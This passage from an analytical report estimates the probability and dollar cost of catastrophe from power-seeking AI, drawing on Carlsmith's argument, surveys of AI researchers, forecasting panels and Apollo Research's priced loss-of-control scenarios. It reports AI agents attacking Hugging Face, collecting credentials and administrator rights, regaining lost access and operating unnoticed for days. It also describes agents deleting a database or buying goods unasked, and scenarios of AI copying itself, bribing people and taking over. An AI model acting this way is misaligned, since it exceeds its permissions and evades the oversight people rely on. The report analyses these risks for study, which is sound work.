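Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his credences multiplied to only 0.4% and would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. These comparisons suggest that multiplying step by step biases estimates downward, though they do not show that direct estimates are better. A vivid story can make a direct guess too high, and Soares and Kokotajlo both set their overall figures higher partly because they distrust multiplication. For the superforecasters, some of the gap may arise because multiplying the group's medians can give a different result from taking the median of the individual products.

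Even so, the gaps are about fivefold at most, while the reviewers' estimates of disempowerment differ by a factor of about three million. The number of steps can explain why Carlsmith's answer might be 10% or 20% instead of 5%, but it explains very little of the disagreement between Soares and Thorstad.

### What has changed since 2021

Carlsmith later condensed the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for an Oxford University Press collection. In October 2023 he responded to the superforecasters' review, saying he had moved only somewhat towards their numbers because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he had already allowed for other thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he did. But he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, both because of their answers and because markets and most academic economists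 did not expect explosive growth from AI. He was least inclined to defer to their 40% for the catastrophe premise, which he sees largely as a matter of ethics.

The events of 2025 and 2026 are most relevant to feasibility and incentives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could clearly plan, but the accounts contain no comparison with the best human hackers, so they don't establish advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Still, a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems before 2070 now looks far too high. It is also harder to doubt the incentives to build them now that companies sell agents for general use.

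If both premises are certain and Carlsmith's other credences stay the same, the chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 rises to 26%, of permanent disempowerment to 10.4%, and of existential catastrophe to 9.9%. But the other credences probably should change. When Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress. Early arrival leaves less time for research and more time before 2070 for something to go wrong. Soares likewise said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

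Evidence on how hard alignment is is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack although OpenAI considered it fit for public release, so a model can be attractive to use and still seek access it should not have. But the premise concerns how systems would behave in the situations they actually meet, and OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that such attacks are much rarer in normal use. If that result holds as models improve, developers may be able to prevent much of the harm without fully correcting a model's goals.

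Carlsmith expected that warning shots would come before large-scale damage and that people would respond to them. The incidents were warning shots, and they caused a tiny fraction of $1 trillion in damage. The response has been uneven. OpenAI missed early signs of the attack, but afterwards it paused some training and began rewriting its safety policy. This is better than the complete failure to learn that Soares predicted, though nobody yet knows whether the changes will last under commercial pressure.

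The incidents provide almost no evidence about the disempowerment premise, which concerns what people could do after failures thousands of times as costly. They do expose a gap in the list of premises. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, while Carlsmith's damage premise concerns systems that someone has put into use. He mentions unintentional release as a route to catastrophe outside his six premises, and it was the main addition Soares had in mind. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for all such omissions, which now looks small because agents have already taken this route once.

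## Surveys and forecasting panels

Only a few dozen people have published probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Other researchers have put shorter questions to much larger groups, including thousands of AI researchers. The answers provide some evidence about how likely an irreversible catastrophe is, but much less about economic damage, because survey designers have rarely asked about it.

### Asking AI researchers

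Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 2,778 people, 15% of those invited, took part in the October 2023 survey. The 2022 survey drew on two venues instead of six and had 738 participants, a response rate of 17%.

Participants gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

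| What causes the outcome | Median, 2023 | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second version of the question comes closest to covering harm from power-seeking. Its median answer is twice as high as the first version's, but it should be no higher, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. The share who said this differs by only four percentage points between the versions, and chance could explain that gap because different people answered each version.

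Another change of wording had a clearer effect. All participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version in the table. People may give a disaster a higher probability when it is the only outcome they are asked about.

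AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first version of the question rose from 5% to 10%, but this may overstate the rise in concern. The mean rose only to 18.3%, and 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%, so a shift of a few percentage points in that share could have doubled the median.

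The mean is more useful than the median for calculating an expected loss, because an analyst with no reason to trust one respondent over another would average their probabilities. In 2023 the mean was more than three times the median. But high answers strongly affect the mean, and some respondents may write 50% when they have no idea.

None of these figures separates extinction from disempowerment. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much probability respondents meant to assign to each. She sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low, since several respondents wrote in other outcomes.

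The first version also covers catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, such as a war fought with weapons it designed, so the researchers' 5% can't be used to check Carlsmith's 5.4% for permanent disempowerment, although the numbers are close. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 38% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, ahead of misaligned systems, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

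### When a catastrophe becomes total

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death and extinction separately in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

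In one question, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. In another, AI causes extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Almost any extinction would also count as a catastrophe in the first sense, so dividing one probability by the other shows how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to become total:

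P(extinction | catastrophe) ≈ P(extinction) / P(catastrophe)

The table applies this to the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes together come from the institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe becomes total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
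| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts in all fields, any cause | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The AI experts thought extinction nearly eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' forecasts imply fairly similar chances that an AI-caused catastrophe would end in extinction. They disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

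The superforecasters' medians imply that 18% of AI catastrophes by 2100 would end in extinction, compared with no more than about 2% of nuclear or biological catastrophes. This fits the argument that a capable adversary, unlike a war or a disease, might keep going until nobody could stop it. For AI catastrophes by 2030, the share is only 1%. An increase over time would be expected if later systems are more capable, but the 2030 share means little by itself because the underlying probabilities are so small (0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction).

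These ratios are rough because each divides a group's median on one question by its median on another, and the median forecaster may not be the same person on both. The medians are also uncertain. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' extinction figure and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts'. If the catastrophe figures stay fixed, the ratios across those intervals range from 5% to 35% for the superforecasters and from 4% to 83% for the experts.

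The ratio also does not measure disempowerment. Some participants doubted that AI would cause extinction because killing everyone would be a huge logistical task and an AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. These are reasons to expect survivors, who might still have no say in what happened next. Since extinction is a form of permanent disempowerment, 18% to 25% is best read as a lower limit on how often such a catastrophe would leave humanity permanently disempowered. A takeover that killed nobody would not count in either question.

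The figures also can't replace Carlsmith's 40% for the step from damage to disempowerment, because $1 trillion of damage need not involve any deaths.

### What argument could not settle

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would combine their strengths and reach agreement, but on most risks they did not agree. One participating superforecaster thought the discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, partly because the organisers had spread it over 59 questions.

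The institute then ran a smaller, more focused exercise, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 22 participants came from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of about 170. Neither group moved far towards the other, even after long discussion.

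The sceptics and the worried group found some questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress produced no such abilities. The attack on Hugging Face provided part of such a demonstration, but it did not show that agents could hold out for long against people trying to remove them.

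The two groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing and which bad outcomes to count. The sceptics expected society to change more slowly and to have more chances to respond.

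### Deaths and dollars in the 2026 panels

The institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel answered a later round, on catastrophic risks, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

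According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, but the panels are too different to conclude from this that concern has fallen.

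Combining these two figures would require a probability for each scenario, which the panel has not given. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a probability and later corrected the wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. It is not a probability because someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Treating the figure as a probability anyway, and applying the slow-progress risk to the other scenarios, gives a combined risk of (0.23 × 10%) + (0.77 × 2%), or about 3.8%.

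LEAP participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts here, though they are usually less worried about extinction.

The answer is almost useless for estimating costs because the question counts harm that meets either of two very unequal thresholds. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, a two-hundredth of the alternative threshold. One bad accident at a chemical plant could cause that many deaths. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so passive failures and human misuse probably account for much of the 62%.

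The panel's cybercrime forecasts are only in dollars. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Even $93 billion is less than a tenth of $1 trillion. These totals cover fraud of every kind and leave out losses not reported to the FBI, so they are a poor guide to the harm a power-seeking AI might do.

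*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a higher threshold for deaths. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds intangible civilisation-scale harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

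The experts put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carry on as they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes misalignment. MIT Sloan reports that this figure fell to 12% with cost-effective precautions.

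These answers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance to an event by 2031 that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The 18 risks overlap, and the MIT study also counted intangible harms, which explains some of the gap. But the MIT study's experts rated the risks one at a time, which may have inflated their estimates in the same way as asking about a disaster by itself.

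Neither panel estimated how much damage misaligned systems would do by seeking power. In a useful survey, each expert would estimate that damage alone, in dollars, giving one loss with a 10% chance of being exceeded and another with a 1% chance. They would estimate deaths and lasting loss of control separately. The closest existing estimate is the superforecasters' implied 10% probability for Carlsmith's trillion-dollar premise.

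### How far to trust the answers

Survey results can depend more on who answers than on the question. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked researchers, whose mean was 16.2%. The surveys differed in date and slightly in wording, and people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

AI Impacts tried to keep worried researchers from being overrepresented in its 2023 survey. It mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and offered participants $50. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the result by replying in greater numbers. However, many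 of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

Selection is a more serious concern in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

Surveys that require a number also leave out people who think nobody can give one. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematicians put it at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

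Even when people are willing to give a number, it may depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction from AI, their answers fell by a factor of nearly a million if the question first listed some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that its own respondents are unlikely to write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%. That is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tried the same experiment on AI researchers.

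No forecaster has a track record on human extinction, so the best available test is how well they predict AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% probability to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

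Looking only at advances that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, so a fair comparison would also include advances that didn't happen. Still, 2.3% was a poor forecast, and it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates. But correcting their view of progress would close only part of the gap between them and the experts. When the institute asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose from about 0.2% to 1%, compared with the experts' 3%.

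AI researchers have also been wrong about power-seeking. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. The only one they considered less likely than not was taking actions to gain power. OpenAI's agents were already collecting credentials and administrator rights in 2026, though some respondents may have had more ambitious actions in mind.

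## Putting dollar figures on written scenarios

Surveys contain few dollar estimates, but many writers have described how an AI disaster would unfold. An analyst can put a dollar figure on such a scenario by finding a past event with a similar outcome and using its cost as the estimate. The fullest attempt is *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies whether advanced AI models deceive people or pursue misaligned goals.

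They mainly wanted to help policymakers tell mild losses of control from severe ones, and they used dollar figures to sort the scenarios. Half of the figures come from existing estimates, and the other half are what they call back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### From 130 works to twelve prices

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explain in detail how an AI system brings about some outcome, either as a story or as an argument. They kept the passages that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. The definitions differ on whether a recoverable loss counts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they later get it back. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases where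 people have no clear path to regaining control.

Forty scenarios passed this test. Only 12 of them had an outcome specific enough to price, and those 12 come from just eight works.

| Outcome of the scenario | Basis of the price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth and a price for each life | $543.5 trillion each |
| An engineered virus kills many people | Death of 25% to 35% of humanity, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion |
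| Decades of economic dislocation | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Biological weapons throw the world into chaos | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Paralysed infrastructure | Hurricanes Maria and Sandy | $13.3 trillion |
| Skirmishes between automated militaries | A conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| Months of blackouts | The value of undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| An email tool makes people anxious | Medical costs of anxiety disorders | $6.32 billion a year |
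| An AI system steals money and bribes people | The sum stolen | $3 billion |

Ten of the twelve scenarios cost more than Carlsmith's $1 trillion, but this doesn't mean most losses of control would. People who write about AI disasters tend to choose dramatic ones, and the last filter favours outcomes that somebody has already priced. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this problem for extinction, which is easy to price because it is clear-cut. The 28 scenarios without a price might be cheaper or more expensive.

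The list also includes scenarios in which the AI system neither seeks power nor works against the people who want to stop it. In the military scenario, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and both sides escalate. In the email scenario, a writing assistant gradually makes its users distrust one another, and it takes years for everyone to notice.

### Three degrees of lost control

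Stix and colleagues sort losses of control into three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Their examples include the Replit agent that deleted a live database and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest ones. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control, such as extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible. Eight of the twelve priced scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

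Stix and colleagues based the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control on the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, led by the US Department of Homeland Security. The assessment set the economic losses at which an event becomes a matter of national concern at $100 million for hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues chose the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. Like the $1 billion in California's SB 53, the $1.4 billion figure is a threshold for official action.

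They point out that none of the priced scenarios falls below this threshold, and infer that writers do not use "loss of control" for the sort of failure that already happens. The inference is shaky because the least costly scenario is only about twice the threshold, and its $3 billion price is based on the phrase "billions of dollars". If the phrase had been "hundreds of millions", the same events would have counted as a deviation.

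The attack on Hugging Face is difficult to classify with a dollar threshold. Nobody has published a total, but if the attack cost less than $1.4 billion, the threshold would class it as a deviation, even though OpenAI's agents operated for days without the company noticing and later regained access they had lost. Apollo Research calls the three degrees "approximate rather than numerically sharp", so classifying a case like this requires judging how hard the system was to stop.

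Their graph of the scenarios also needs care. It runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this logarithmic scale, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100 and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. The paralysed-infrastructure scenario scores 89 and extinction scores almost 100, so they look close together even though extinction costs about 41 times as much.

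### A depression and two hurricanes

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined an economy of automated companies that people can no longer easily stop. In the best case, people manage to shut it down and then endure decades of economic dislocation. To price this outcome, Stix and colleagues used the first three years of the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15%. They applied the same fall to the world's present annual output:

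0.15 × $111.3 trillion = $16.7 trillion

This gap covers a single year, but the story describes decades. Twenty years with output 15% lower would cost $334 trillion, before discounting later losses. Stix and colleagues call their figure extremely conservative, but leaving out the later years also affects how the scenario compares with human extinction. After about 33 years, the lost output would exceed the price they put on extinction, even though people would still be alive and able to rebuild.

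The estimate for paralysed infrastructure depends even more on the comparison. In Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux's scenario, a cybersecurity system locks administrators out and disrupts government, banking, healthcare and transport. People disconnect the affected systems, but the AI remains in backups and in the software built into hardware, so recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues thought the cost might be similar to that of a severe hurricane striking the whole United States at once.

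The upper figure is based on Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's annual output. The same share of US output is 0.87 × $29.18 trillion, or $25.4 trillion. The lower figure is based on Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with the damage scaled up from the 22 million people affected in New York and New Jersey to the whole country. This gave $1.28 trillion, or roughly $3,800 for each person in the United States. The average of the two figures is $13.3 trillion.

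Choosing a different storm therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 20. The scaling method also matters. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people, so Maria did about $27,000 of damage per person. Applying that figure to every American gives about $9 trillion instead of $25.4 trillion for the same storm.

Sandy's cost is itself uncertain. *Dependency of U.S. Hurricane Economic Loss on Maximum Wind Speed* (2014) puts it at $51.2 billion. Scaled up by population, that comes to about $790 billion, which is below Carlsmith's threshold, though inflation may explain part of the difference from the $1.28 trillion. The same study estimates how a storm's cost grows with its wind speed V and its size R:

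L = 10⁻³·⁷⁷ × V⁴·²⁸ × R²·⁵²

Sandy's winds were weaker than average for the storms in the study, but it was about 3.4 times the average size. According to the formula, an average-sized Sandy would have done about one twenty-first of the damage. If it had still affected 22 million people, the national figure would be about $61 billion. It would probably have affected fewer people, so the national figure would fall by less than that. An analyst can't determine from a story about locked-out administrators what size of hurricane to use.

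Hurricanes also do a different kind of harm, because much of their cost is rebuilding homes and power lines, which a software lockout might leave intact. But a damage total leaves out the income people lose afterwards. Climate Impact Lab's *the mind bending and heart breaking economics of hurricane maria* estimated that if incomes grew at their earlier rate, Puerto Ricans would need 26 years to return to their previous incomes.

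There is also no standard correction to apply. *Economic activity and climate change* (2022), a research review, cites a 2010 study of 28 Caribbean countries that found no significant average effect of cyclones on income, with gains in some sectors such as construction and losses in others such as tourism. It also cites a 2016 survey that concluded cyclones do more economic harm than researchers had thought.

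The error bars on the graph do not capture this uncertainty. They are 50% confidence intervals, which Stix and colleagues calculated with a standard formula for small samples, the t-distribution. With only two estimates, a and b, the formula gives:

(a + b)/2 ± |a − b|/2

The interval runs exactly from one estimate to the other. For paralysed infrastructure, it runs from the Sandy estimate to the Maria estimate, and would have been much narrower if the researchers had picked two similar storms. A 95% interval from the same two numbers would run from about −$140 trillion to +$167 trillion. The formula is meant for random samples, but the researchers did not choose these hurricanes at random.

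The two pandemic scenarios show the same sensitivity without difficult statistics. In one, by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, an AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons across the world. In the other, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, an AI system releases a lethal virus and a "significant number of people could die". Neither passage gives a death toll. Stix and colleagues compared the first with Covid-19 and the second with the Black Death, so they put the cost of the second about eight times higher.

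Even for Covid-19, the estimated cost depends on what economists include. Carlsmith cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the United States alone, which is higher than the $14.4 trillion used here for the whole world because it also includes a dollar value for deaths and illness.

### Pricing each megawatt-hour

The blackout estimate is easier to check because it does not depend on a single past disaster. In this second scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, AI systems that manage electricity grids impose longer and more frequent blackouts, take control of power plants and eventually block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the unmet demand by the value of lost load, which is what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they don't receive. A study of Texas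 estimated this loss at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour for outages of 8 to 16 hours.

- **Low estimate:** 82.04 million MWh × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion
- **High estimate:** 245.97 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The paper misprints the low estimate as $0.82 billion. The average it reports, $2.26 trillion, is correct only if both figures are in trillions.

Readers can substitute other inputs. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss passes $1 trillion when about 6% of demand goes unmet. At $15,000, the threshold is about 4%. Small changes near the bottom of the assumed range can therefore determine whether the scenario counts as trillion-dollar damage.

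Comparing the high estimate with total output gives a rough check. The US share is about $2.2 trillion, which means that losing 15% of its electricity would cost the country 30% of what its economy produces in three months. That is possible, since an outage can cost a factory or a hospital far more than the power itself is worth, but it is a severe assumption for a whole quarter.

The value of a megawatt-hour would probably change during that time. People would buy generators and move work to the hours when they had power, which would reduce the loss. Failed water pumps and spoiled medicines would increase it.

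Economists can also disagree about the cost of a blackout that has already happened. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) examined the power cuts that Hurricane Ian caused in Florida in 2022. It estimated the direct loss in electricity demand at $43.2 million based on interruptions to households, and at $99.1 million based on the kilowatt-hours they missed. The estimates differ by a factor of 2.3 even before adding the effects on other businesses, and they cover only a small part of the harm.

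The most important inputs, a 5% to 15% shortfall lasting three months, are assumptions that Stix and colleagues made to turn a vague scenario into a dollar figure. An engineer who knows the grid could judge whether they are realistic. This is a large advantage over the hurricane comparison, because nobody can look up which storm a cybersecurity failure most resembles.

### One price for severity and persistence

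Stix and colleagues describe each scenario by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people it harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the damage it has already started. They argue that cost can represent both, since worse disasters generally cost more, and so do longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises.

They then use the same dollar figure for both measures, explaining that the scenarios seldom include much detail about persistence and that they think the two measures are nearly equivalent in these cases. Every scenario therefore lies on the graph's diagonal, so the second axis adds no information.

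An event's cost doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to stop, though a blackout usually costs more the longer it lasts. For example, in the scenario with the lowest dollar figure, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an AI system hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people to approve the system's changes to software. Anyone who tries to stop them finds their bank account empty and is harassed wherever they go online.

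This is one of the clearest cases of power-seeking on the list, and the system would be very hard to remove. The scenario ranks as the mildest of the twelve because the $3 billion figure covers only the theft. Some of that money isn't a loss to society, since the people who take the bribes gain it. The figure also leaves out what the system might do with its new position, which is the main reason to fear it.

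The estimate for Barnett and Gillen's pandemic scenario has a similar gap. In the scenario, the AI system copies itself to data centres around the world before it contacts any terrorists. The $14.4 trillion figure covers a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, but not any further harm from the copies, which could still be running after the pandemic ended.

An analyst could avoid the problem by estimating separately the cost and how long people would take to regain control. The blackout scenario would be listed as "$2.26 trillion, three months" and the theft as "$3 billion, no clear end", so a reader could see that the cheaper scenario might be the more dangerous. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may be an imperfect measure of severity and suggest that later researchers might use health or wellbeing instead. That would help with scenarios such as the anxious email users, but analysts would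 still need to measure persistence separately.

### Disempowerment at the price of extinction

A footnote in the report excludes human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". Yet two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues assign both scenarios the full dollar value of extinction, $543.5 trillion. This figure is the average of two estimates, one based on the world's wealth and the other on a dollar value for each life.

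This is defensible for Dung, since the price matches the outcome he considers most likely. It fits Carlsmith's argument much less well, because he leaves open whether disempowered people would survive. Multiplying his 5.4% probability of permanent disempowerment by $543.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $29 trillion, but this assumes that disempowerment always kills everyone.

The method can't easily be extended to harm to survivors. If people were left comfortable but powerless, a price per life lost would give a loss of zero. The world's wealth would still exist, and an analyst would have to decide whether property counts as lost when its owners can no longer control it. Depending on that decision, the estimate could be zero or the full $487 trillion that Stix and colleagues use for world wealth.

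Stix and colleagues place the upper boundary of their scale at existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. A world where people are alive but permanently powerless would meet that description. Stix and colleagues found no method in earlier research for expressing the boundary as a number, so for illustration they set it at roughly the price of extinction, which fits such a world less well than their definition does.

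The four extinction scenarios all give $543.5 trillion because they use the same calculation. They therefore count as one estimate, and the match between them is not evidence that the figure is right.

### Could it happen?

Stix and colleagues say they do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so each dollar figure is only the size of the loss if the scenario happens. The $13.3 trillion infrastructure scenario adds $133 billion to the expected loss if its probability is 1%, but only $1.33 billion if its probability is one in 10,000.

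Carlsmith leaves open how far the damage might exceed $1 trillion. Averaging these prices would give a useful estimate only if each scenario were weighted by its probability. Six of the bounded scenarios cost more than $1 trillion, and their unweighted average is about $28.7 trillion. The deadlier pandemic accounts for 70% of their combined cost, and without it the average falls to $10.4 trillion. The result would therefore depend heavily on whether one group of researchers had included that scenario.

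A 2025 study by the research institute RAND asked whether an AI system could physically cause human extinction, rather than what extinction would cost in dollars. The researchers considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, The Sociable reported. They concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could do considerable damage if someone programmed it to and it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

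ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the study as finding that it would be possible but extremely difficult for AI to kill off humans, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

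Cost and feasibility differ most near extinction. A virus that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. At $50,000 a life, their deaths would add $40 billion, less than a hundredth of 1% of the estimated cost of extinction, so whether they lived would barely change the estimate. For a feasibility study, reaching them is the hard part. In the extinction scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, drones hunt down the few people who survive a biological attack, including some in bunkers and on submarines, but the scenario's estimated cost doesn't depend on whether drones could find them.

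RAND's finding is a reason to lower the estimated probability of extinction, though it does not provide a number. It is much less relevant to disempowerment, which people could survive. Training could also produce harmful objectives that nobody chose, so the condition that someone programs the system to do damage is less reassuring than it sounds.

In June 2026, Apollo Research published a map of how using AI in AI research could lead to a loss of control. Tracing the steps is closer to what RAND did than to putting a dollar figure on the outcome, and it could show where people might be able to intervene.

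The same kind of work could improve the dollar estimates. For the blackout scenario, engineers would need to find out whether AI systems could spend three months preventing grid operators from restoring supply by hand. If the operators could restore it in three days, the high estimate would fall from $3.69 trillion to about $120 billion.

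## Loss distributions, heavy tails and insurance

Estimates of what a scenario would cost do not include how often it would happen. Insurers model the number of losses from storms, fires and cyberattacks separately from the size of each loss. The main mathematical argument for very large estimates of harm comes from these models.

### Frequency and severity

Frequency is the number of losses in a year, and severity is the size of each. In the simplest version, the compound Poisson model, losses arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Their sizes are independent of one another and come from a single distribution with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The annual loss then has:

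- **Expected value:** λ × ξ
- **Variance:** λ × (σ² + ξ²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents cause 200 small incidents a year that cost an average of $1 million each, and one serious failure every 50 years that costs $20 billion. The small incidents contribute $200 million to the expected annual loss. The serious failures contribute 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million, so the total is $600 million.

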